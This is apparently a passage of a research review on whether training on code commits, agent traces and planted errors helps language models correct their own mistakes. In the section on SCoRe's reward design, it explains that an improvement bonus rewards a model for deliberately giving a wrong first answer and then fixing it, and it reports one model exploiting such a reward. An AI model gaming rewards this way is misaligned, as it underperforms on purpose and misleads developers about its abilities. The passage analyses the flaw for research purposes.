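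The team also turned the model into an agent by fine-tuning it on up to 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. With about 8 million tokens of these records, Kimi-Dev did as well as the original Qwen model did with about 400 million. The midtrained model without the later stages did worse at first but caught up after 200 records, which suggests that midtraining provided much of the benefit. We can't tell how much of that benefit came from human commits and how much from the synthetic data.

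In this experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how often the agents corrected their own failed repairs. They counted the cases each agent had solved after its first repair, before it reran the tests, and again at the end. Over three runs on 500 issues, the agent based on the original Qwen model had solved 484 cases after its first repair and 94 more by the end. The agent based on Kimi-Dev had solved 605 and then 113 more. Of the cases still unsolved after the first repair, the Qwen agent therefore went on to solve about 9% and the Kimi-Dev agent about 13%. However, the agents could run tests to see when something was still wrong, and writing those tests also contributed to the gain. The result is evidence that the whole training recipe helps a model use feedback on its own work, but it doesn't show that the model finds its errors unaided.

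### Commits with and without agent traces

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the human records from the synthetic ones. The recipe, developed at NVIDIA, is mostly human-made material, with pull requests making up 41% of the tokens and whole repositories 20%. Another 10% are agent traces, which are logs of AI agents using tools, testing their changes and recovering from failures.

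The team took one version of a model called Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and midtrained it for 100 billion tokens, once with the traces and once without. They then gave both models, and the original, the same fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved in SWE-bench Verified and in its multilingual counterpart:

| Midtraining | Verified, short fine-tuning | Verified, full fine-tuning | Multilingual, full fine-tuning |
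|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Without agent traces | 56.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 |
| With agent traces | 57.9 | 63.5 | 59.6 |

Midtraining without traces raised the Verified score by 0.8 points after full fine-tuning and lowered it by 1.0 point after short fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, so these results are compatible with no effect.

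The benefit of the traces is more credible, even though it also rests on one training run per version. The team tested the models in six agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), and the model with traces scored higher in all six. On average, the original model resolved 48.1% of Verified, the model without traces 49.9% and the model with traces 59.8%.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that cleaned pull requests gave a large improvement on the same benchmark. The most likely explanation is the amount of fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used about 75,000 examples, whereas NVIDIA's full fine-tuning covered 100 billion tokens, mostly logs of another model working as an agent. A model already trained so heavily on repairing code may gain less from training on pull requests. NVIDIA's newer model also started from a much higher level.

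Agent traces contain the failed attempts between one working version and the next, which commits usually lack. Negara and colleagues found that programmers often overwrite changes before committing them, but in an agent trace the model can read the wrong change, the failed test and the second try. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) also favours records that preserve everything an agent would have seen as it worked. Its recipe outperformed Kimi-Dev's with less than half as many midtraining tokens.

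Traces also pose a masking problem, because much of their text is tool output, such as test logs and file listings. Yang and colleagues trained their model to predict this output along with the agent's actions, hoping that it would learn how its environment behaves. When Singhal and colleagues did the same, their model scored 27.5% on Verified, compared with 37.8% when they masked the output. Masking had a much smaller effect in OctoPack, although there the masked text was faulty code, not tool output.

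### Following a file through its changes

The clearest effect of training on commits appeared in a test called LoCoDiff. The model receives the complete history of a file, from its first version through every later diff, and has to write out the file as it now stands. A short history might look like this:

```
First version:
  price = 10
  tax = 2

Commit 1:
- tax = 2
+ tax = 3

Commit 2:
- price = 10
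+ price = 12
```

The right answer is a price of 12 and a tax of 3. Real histories can be far longer, and an answer is correct only if it matches the file character for character.

NVIDIA's diff data includes 377,618 documents of this kind, from repositories that don't appear in the test. Each contains a file's first version, its commits in order and its final version. The rest of the diff data consists of edits that span several files. Singhal and colleagues midtrained two copies of Nemotron for 10 billion tokens each. The copy trained without diff data exactly reconstructed 1.3% of the 198 test files, or two or three files, while the copy whose training text was half diff data reconstructed 29.8%, or about 59. Each result again comes from a single training run, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

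Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the task, since the training documents have the same form as the test. The model still had to apply changes in the right order to files it hadn't trained on, so it did learn to keep track of a file's state. An agent needs this skill to know what its code looks like after a series of edits. But git does the same job perfectly, and the job doesn't require judging whether a change was wise. If a commit introduced a bug, the right answer includes it. Singhal and colleagues also found that LoCoDiff and similar measures didn't reliably predict how well a model would do after fine-tuning.

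There is weaker evidence that commits teach a model to make small, targeted changes. In one of their experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same kind of commits in two formats. In one, it wrote out the whole new file, most of which it could copy. In the other, it wrote only the changed lines, with line numbers supplied in the input. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed:

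| Training | Python | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Commits as whole files | 3.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Commits as changed lines | 9.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

Only the version that wrote the changed lines improved in all three languages. The scores are very low, and *To Diff or Not to Diff?* reports the opposite for a larger model, which did much better with whole programs. Still, OctoCoder's extra 7.3 points from commits and the gains from Clean-PR both suggest that a model trained on commits is somewhat better at changing the right lines and leaving the others alone when it is given faulty code and told that something is wrong with it.

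## Correcting other people's errors and correcting one's own

A bug-fix commit exists because a programmer noticed a bug, so a model trained on it never has to detect the bug itself. A model checking its own answer has to detect that it may have made a mistake, find the mistake, and leave everything else unchanged. Learning to fix bugs that other people noticed might help a model correct its own work, but the evidence gives several reasons to doubt it.

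### From early failures to reasoning models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models a question, asked them to review their answers, and then asked the question again with the review in view. They called this intrinsic self-correction, because nothing told the model whether its first answer was right. They also ran a version in which a program that knew the right answers ended the process as soon as the model got there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

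| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the program's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the program, reviewing made the answers worse. GPT-3.5's collapse on common-sense questions probably has to do with their multiple-choice format. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often sound relevant and that asking for a review makes the model more likely to pick another one. In maths, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

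The program helped because it kept the models from changing correct answers. The models could often reach the right answer on another try, but they couldn't tell when they needed one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) similarly reports that models can correct reasoning errors if someone tells them where the errors are.

These results no longer describe what models can do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often reconsider their steps. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Only DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had no meaningful loss of accuracy. The other models sometimes recovered, and two non-reasoning models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, did about as well on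 a mathematics benchmark as QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model.

A separate round of review adds little for a model that already checks its work. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from this for DeepSeek-V3, which it counts as a reasoning model. But developers got models to check their work mostly by rewarding right answers or by having them imitate long reasoning, so this progress is weak evidence about training on revision histories.

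### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, later revised) tries to separate these two causes. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the words "The answer is 3" appear at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written them. The model continues from there without being asked to check anything.

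Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with real errors from a language model's solutions. The score is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. From the two scores, Tsui calculates what the benchmark calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

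On school maths, for example, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. A blind spot of zero would mean that the position of the error made no difference.

A ratio can hide how good the model is. On the harder problems, Llama's blind spot was 88.9%, which looks similar, but its two scores were only 18.1% and 2.0%.

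Across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was also present in two of Anthropic's models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average accuracies of the 14 models, in percent, show how much each kind of problem contributes:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
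|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

Some of the gap may come from where the error appears in the conversation rather than from who made it. When the wrong answer is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch without noticing the error, but when it is in the model's own reply, that reply already looks finished, so stopping is natural. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two explanations.

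### Words that signal a correction

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. To test this, he counted seven words and phrases that often introduce a correction, including "Wait", "Hold on" and "However". In five widely used fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two datasets of text generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. The count is crude because "But" and "However" have many other uses, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

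Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the two reasoning datasets. This reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average:

| Problems | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Own-reply accuracy before | Own-reply accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| School maths | 97.1% | 34.7% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| Harder maths | 88.9% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

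The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the effect of the training, because the model also got worse at handling errors in the user's message on two of the three sets. Its score fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on school maths. This decline shrinks the blind spot even if self-correction stays the same. Still, the last two columns show that most of the improvement is real. Over 98% of the training examples weren't about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit.

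It's harder to say which part of the examples produced the habit. They contain long reasoning as well as corrections, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to detect a mistake. Tsui credits a large share of the effect to the corrections, based on a comparison run, but the texts in that run still included the elimination of wrong options one by one, which is much like self-correction.

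Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This is strong evidence that the models could often have fixed the planted errors, but weaker evidence that they can correct themselves, because whoever adds the word is giving the model a hint. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so "Wait" would have to follow every answer. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how many correct answers a model would abandon after the same hint. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it could be many.

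If Tsui is right about the cause, ordinary training on revision histories may do little for self-correction. An edit pair is much like a user's message followed by a reply, so the model practices correcting errors in text it is given, which it already does well. The training data contain no examples of the model writing something wrong, stopping and changing course.

### Changing only the label

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the role of authorship more directly. They inserted a false claim into a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only tasks on which the model had failed to point out the error. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory.

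Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the false sum in none of the 30 maths tasks when the sum appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 86.7% when it also appeared as a memory entry. Relabelling the claim produced a statistically significant increase in explicit rejections in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because each combination had only 30 tasks.

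Repetition alone explains little of this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim within the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%. Setting the claim apart with brackets or similar marks raised the rate to between 33% and 40%, and labelling the claim as memory raised the rate to 70%.

However, the final answers barely improved. Qwen got the right answer in 76.7% of tasks when the claim was only in its own reasoning, and in 80.0% when it was also in memory. Llama's score fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models had usually worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim. The label mainly affected whether they said that something was wrong.

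This suggests that a simple request to check could remove much of the blind-spot gap in final answers. In *Self-Correction Bench*, where the model was not asked to check its work, Llama-3.3-70B recovered from only 27.5% of the school maths errors in its own reply. The two tests plant errors differently, so the comparison is rough. Reasoning models again had less trouble. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim every time, wherever it appeared, although Chen and colleagues ran only 57 trials with it.

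Tsui found further evidence that the label matters in the internal activity of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, Tsui averaged the difference in activity between when an error was in the model's own reply and when the same error was in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed its own errors raised its accuracy in school maths from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Even 31.4% is less than half of the 65.2% that Llama scored on errors in the user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the model's activity in the direction of this difference, so it seems to work in some other way.

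A practical response is to have the model review its work in a new session, where the work is presented as somebody else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this and cites the blind spot as a reason, but doesn't measure whether the new session removes it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of the errors in these experiments come from researchers, scripts or other models. Tsui also tested models on their own errors, taken from existing collections of wrong answers. When Tsui put these errors in the user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

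The formula for the blind spot isn't useful here because the test included only errors that the models had already left uncorrected, which set their accuracy in their own replies at zero. Tsui therefore treats the range as a minimum for the share of errors that the models could have caught. But the models still missed about nine in ten of their own errors even when the errors seemed to be somebody else's. The samples are small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

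Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted errors in school maths when they were in the user's message, but from only 9.9% of its own errors in ProcessBench. ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, but removing the two hardest sets raised the figure only to 12.4%. For natural errors, the label therefore seems to be the smaller part of the difficulty. Either the model can't solve the problem, or it still rates its wrong answer as correct and so doesn't change it.

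Stronger models aren't necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that the stronger model avoids shallow mistakes, so the ones it does make are deeper and harder to fix.

Training on planted errors has the same problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) taught three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve miniature sudokus step by step. In a fifth of the training examples, they replaced some correct steps with wrong ones, which they masked, and followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step.

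Wu and colleagues then gave the models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some errors came from the script that had produced the training errors. Others came from a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the trained model announced a mistake:

| Model and task | Script's errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
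| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last row, the model corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the script's errors. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake.

The script can produce the errors that models naturally make. When Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and ran the script 10,000 times at each spot, it reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. The script's errors probably differ from a model's own in where they occur. The script puts a wrong digit in a random place, where the model may rate it as unlikely, whereas a model makes its own errors where it rates the wrong digit as plausible. Earlier research on SCoRe, a training method that uses a model's own attempts, had already found that training on errors that don't match the model's own leads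 to poor self-correction.

This counts against training on revision histories, since human errors probably resemble a model's errors less than the script's errors did. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were narrow, so the result may not hold for a large model trained on millions of varied corrections.

A model can also learn to look as though it is correcting itself, so a rise in the number of corrections isn't evidence that it has become better at correcting itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed Llama-3.1-8B off topic by altering its internal activity. They fine-tuned it on invented replies that begin off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. The more of these replies it trained on, the more often it tried to correct itself, but its attempts were no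 more successful. The researchers kept altering its activity throughout, which may have made success impossible.

### A mathematical explanation that doesn't work

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the gap. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A small disturbance in one state affects the next. If a matrix J₁ describes this effect for the first step, J₂ for the second and so on, their product, F, describes the effect over T steps. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Roughly, if F is applied repeatedly, disturbances eventually grow when ρ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

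The theory makes two main claims. The first is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its errors then grow until the model can no longer detect them. The second concerns words like "Wait". The theory gives each word a strength κ between 0 and 1, depending on how much it changes the hidden state, and claims that the word triggers a correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

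The first claim doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. According to the proof, an error in the user's message enters as fixed text, whereas the model's own error enters as a disturbance in the hidden state. But in *Self-Correction Bench*, both errors are fixed text that Tsui wrote or selected in advance, and the wording is the same in both cases. The theory has no term for the speaker, so it can't explain why the results differ when the same error appears in the user's message instead of the model's.

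It's also unclear why a growing disturbance would be harder to detect. An error that strongly affects everything after it might be easier to notice. In the proof, the effect even exceeds "the detection threshold", yet the conclusion is that the model can't detect the error. Conversely, if a disturbance fades, the model may have forgotten the error without fixing it.

The second claim fails where it is needed. Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ = 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which they say has a blind spot. The threshold is then

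(1 − 1.31) / (1 + 1.31) = −0.13

Since κ can't be negative, every word passes the threshold, even one that has no effect. Llama would therefore always correct itself and have no blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more, but their theory predicts a blind spot only in those cases.

They say that the formula explains the success of "Wait", which they give a strength of 0.243. They get this result with ρ = 0.95, for which the threshold is 0.026. But according to their first claim, there is no blind spot at ρ = 0.95 for "Wait" to remove. The inequality also appears to be reversed. In the proof, they derive that κ must be below the threshold but then state that it must be above it. Under the inequality they derive, "Wait" would fail.

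The experiments don't support the theory. The main results are supposed to cover four language models and give a blind spot of 64.5% without any intervention, but the paper's own figures for those models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The 64.5% is identical to Tsui's average for 14 other models. The figure for "Wait", 6.9%, is what remains after reducing 64.5% by 89.3%, the other number from Tsui's summary. At least these two results appear to come from Tsui's figures rather than new measurements. Errors may plausibly spread through later text, but this paper gives no good reason to think that this causes the gap.

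### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on human revision histories of text or code and then measured whether it got better at correcting its own errors unprompted. Some experiments in earlier sections come close. Yang and colleagues counted how often Kimi-Dev repaired its own failed patches, but the model could run tests. Diab trained one model on edit pairs and another on planted errors, so the results don't show whether either skill helps with the other.

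The nearest match, *Revision Matters* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), concerns the layout of app screens. The researchers recorded four professional designers improving computer-generated layouts, and fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemini 1.5 on about 5,500 of these revision histories. They scored the results with FID, which measures how much a set of images differs from a reference set, here the designers' finished layouts. Lower scores are better, and the designers scored about 6.

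The model didn't improve when it revised its own layouts three times in a row. Its scores were 23.2, 23.9 and 23.9 (lower is better). Li and colleagues call this an echo chamber, because the model mostly repeated itself. When they gave it one of the designer's intermediate versions, its score improved to 17.1, and with several, to 10.5.

This result is discouraging for the idea that models learn self-correction from revision histories, but the evidence is limited. The designer's intermediate versions were steps towards the same finished layout that served as the reference, so they contained part of the answer. A layout also has no clear errors to find. And the experiment didn't compare this model's self-revision with that of a model trained only on finished layouts, so the histories may have helped a little or not at all.

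A controlled experiment on code could settle the matter, because tests can show which programs are wrong. Researchers would start with several copies of one model and give each the same amount of further training on different versions of the same material:

| Copy | Training material | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished programs only | Shows the effect of reading more code |
| B | Bug-fix commits as edit pairs | Shows the effect of human corrections |
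| C | The same finished programs, paired with versions that a script has broken | Shows whether the errors need to be human |
| D | The same commits as one continuous reply: the old code (masked), a remark that it is wrong, then the new code | Shows whether the model needs to see the error as its own |

Each copy would then write programs for 1,000 new problems. The researchers would let it continue after each program without asking it to check its work, then ask it neutrally to review the program, and finally put the same program in a user's message with the same request. Using the same request in the last two conditions would separate the effect of authorship from the effect of being asked, which *Self-Correction Bench* can't do. Because the four copies would make different mistakes, each should also review the same set of programs, written by the original model before the extra training.

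Changes to the correct programs matter as much as repairs to the faulty ones. Suppose that a copy gets 700 of the 1,000 problems right, then repairs 30 of its 300 faulty programs but breaks 35 of the correct ones. Its accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.5%. Training several models of each kind would also be necessary, because small differences between single runs may be due to chance.

If B did better than A only on programs in the user's message, it would have learned from the commits to edit but not to correct itself. If B also repaired more of its own programs without being asked, and didn't break more of the correct ones, that would be the first direct evidence that the skill carries over. If D succeeded but B did not, that would suggest that a model can learn to correct itself from revision histories, but that the usual format trains it to correct only other people's work.

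## Training on the model's own mistakes

Researchers can build revision histories from models' mistakes, each followed by its correction, rather than from human records. This reduces the mismatch between human errors and a model's errors, but it requires a reliable way to tell which answers are wrong. Most of this research therefore uses mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

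### Adding mistakes to pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem describes how quantities depend on one another, and the model has to work out each quantity after the ones it depends on. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 = 7.

In these problems, models usually go wrong by starting to compute a quantity before the ones it depends on. An earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), finds that most of the models' errors come from misjudging which quantities are needed or ready to compute, and that many of the errors are systematic rather than random.

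Ye and colleagues therefore planted mistakes of this kind. Before each step, with a fixed probability, their program named a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet and added a special marker meaning "go back", shown here as an arrow. This is a shortened version of one of their solutions:

```
Define daypacks per dance studio as p; so p = 17.
Define daypacks per film studio as ←
Define messenger bags per film studio as W; so W = 13.
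Define film studios at Central High as B; so B = p + W = 7.
Define daypacks per film studio as g; so g = 12 + W + B = 9.
```

The second line is a mistake because the number of daypacks in a film studio depends on W and B, which are still unknown at that point. The last line returns to that number once both are known.

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the models that trained on more mistakes trained on fewer problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The 23-step problems are a hard test because no training problem in that set needed more than 15 steps.

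| Chance of a planted mistake | 23-step problems | All tests | All tests, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 91.8 | – |
| 5% | 78.8 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 81.7 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 88.3 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 40% | 90.2 | 96.4 | – |
| 50% | 94.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Accuracy rose with the number of mistakes in the training data, and masking those mistakes made almost no difference. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, so they hadn't learned to make mistakes at that rate.

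This is probably because the program chose its mistakes at random. Suppose a step has two valid continuations and eight invalid ones. Even if half of all steps in the training data are wrong, each valid continuation appears about 25% of the time and each invalid one about 6%, so a model that favours the most likely continuation will choose a valid one. Real errors are less evenly spread. If most people make the same mistake at a certain point, a model trained without masking could learn that mistake as the most likely continuation. The result is therefore weak evidence that developers can skip masking when they train on human histories.

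Detecting these mistakes was much easier than correcting them. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and added a small classifier that read its internal activity. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when they used it to make the model retry the steps it flagged, accuracy on one set of 23-step problems rose only from 78% to about 80%. Pretraining on mistakes and corrections raised it to as much as 95%. The 99% figure also overstates how well the classifier detects mistakes, because it covers all quantities. When the model had actually made a mistake, a classifier of this kind detected it only about 60% of the time.

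Ye and colleagues then tried to add the skill after pretraining. They took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves computing power by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of new ones. When the fine-tuning data had a 20% chance of a mistake, the models averaged between 85.2% and 92.9% across all tests, depending on the settings. The model had scored 91.8% before fine-tuning, and pretraining on the same kind of data gave 96.2%. Training all the parameters raised the average to 96.9%, but took as much computing power as pretraining the model again.

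They suggest that a model has to revise its internal calculations to recover from a mistake, which may be too large a change for LoRA, and they conclude that corrections belong in pretraining. That conclusion is probably too strong for ordinary language models, because fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces greatly reduced Llama's blind spot in Tsui's experiment. Llama had presumably read some corrections during pretraining, whereas the models in their study had never seen one.

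Inserting real mistakes requires knowing which steps are wrong. Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method that doesn't require this. It names a quantity from later in the solution and then goes back, whether or not that quantity was ready to be computed. With a 10% chance of a fake mistake, the average was 95.5%, about as good as with real ones. With a 50% chance, it fell to 74.6%, far worse than with no mistakes. Diab's Reviser was similarly trained on wrong tokens taken from nearby text, but it rarely deleted a plausible wrong word. The method probably works better here because these models tend to make the same mistake of jumping ahead.

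### Why imitating corrections fails

The obvious way to teach a pretrained model to correct itself is to fine-tune it on examples of it doing so. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition math problems. After every answer, the model was told that there might be an error and that it should correct the error if there was one. It was not told whether its first answer was right.

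They built one training set from cases where the model had fixed its own wrong answer, and another by pairing the model's wrong answers with correct answers it had given to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave correct work alone. The last row of the table shows their own method, SCoRe. All figures are percentages of problems.

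| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections and right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers and right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
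| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitation never improved the second answer by more than 1.8 points over the first. Kumar and colleagues identify two causes.

As the model trains, the errors in its training data stop matching the errors it makes. With more training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model, but worse at correcting the new answers it was producing. Even errors from an earlier version of the same model did not prepare it well to correct its current ones, and human errors would probably be less useful still.

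An experiment on code shows the same split. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on paired programs and tested it on faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. The trained model repaired 59.8% of them, up from 47.3% before training. But when it reviewed its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the untrained model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. The training examples came from a model, not people, but this is direct evidence that training on a fixed set of examples can make a model better at correcting others' work without making it better at correcting its own.

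The other cause is that the model can do well on the training examples without learning to correct anything, by giving its best answer and then repeating it with trivial edits or none. In the most extreme case, the fifth row of the table, reviewing never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the gap between them didn't grow.

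### A bonus for improvement

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages. Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ be the same for the second answer. The main parts of the reward in the first stage are:

stage 1 reward = r₂ − β × (shift in first answers)

The shift measures how far the model's probabilities for first answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model can therefore raise its reward only by improving its second answers. In the second stage, it earns a reward for both answers and a bonus for improving from one to the other:

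stage 2 reward = r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

There is also a mild penalty for moving away from the original model on either answer. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. With α = 2, the four possible outcomes earn:

| First answer | Second answer | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

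The bonus strongly discourages the model from spoiling a correct answer, but it also creates an incentive to cheat. With α = 2, a model that knows the answer earns 2 points if it gives it both times, and 3 if it first gives a wrong answer on purpose and then "corrects" it. Cheating scores higher on average as long as the second answer is right more than two-thirds of the time. The same incentive exists for any α above 1.

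The first stage guards against this because it has no bonus and penalises any change in the first answers. Suppose a deliberately poor first answer incurs a 0.5-point penalty. A correct second answer would then leave the model with 0.5 points instead of 1, so the model has no reason to try it. By the second stage, the model has learned to repair some of its real errors and can earn the bonus without giving poor first answers on purpose. The protection is indirect, though, because the strict penalty on first answers no longer applies once the bonus is introduced. Kumar and colleagues designed the first stage mainly to stop the second answer from copying the first.

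There is no clear sign that their models cheated. Accuracy on first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% in code, a difference of two exercises. However, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which also rewards correcting a flawed first answer, reports that a model exploited such a reward during development. First answers didn't get worse in its final runs, but the paper treats that result only as a safety check, because training improved first answers with or without the reward. A model could in principle get better overall while still getting some first answers wrong in order to correct them.

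Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe changed the effect of a second attempt at math problems from an 11.2-point loss in accuracy to a 4.4-point gain. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The share of answers that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. In code, the model learned to fix more of its mistakes. On the second attempt, it corrected its solutions to 15.2% of the exercises, up from 7.9%, and made correct solutions wrong in 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

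Both stages seem to matter. Without the first stage, the gain in mathematics from the first answer to the second fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. The test had only 500 problems, so each of these differences amounts to about ten problems. Kumar and colleagues also instructed the model to look for errors every time and trained it for only one round of correction.

### Reusing failed attempts

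Two methods from 2026 get more out of each failure. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, used 15,000 questions in mathematics and the same number in programming, and trained on the two subjects separately. The first phase works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a program checks the final answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the researchers add a sentence saying that it is incorrect and that the model will start over. If it is right, they add one saying that the model will rephrase it.
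3. The model continues from there, and the researchers keep the result only if the new answer is correct.
4. They fine-tune the model on about 6,000 of these examples.

The fine-tuning has two objectives. In one, the model receives the first attempt and the added sentence and learns to write the revision. In the other, it learns to write the whole sequence, including the wrong attempt and the statement that it is wrong. The second objective resembles copy D in the experiment proposed in the previous section, except that it uses the model's own errors and doesn't mask them.

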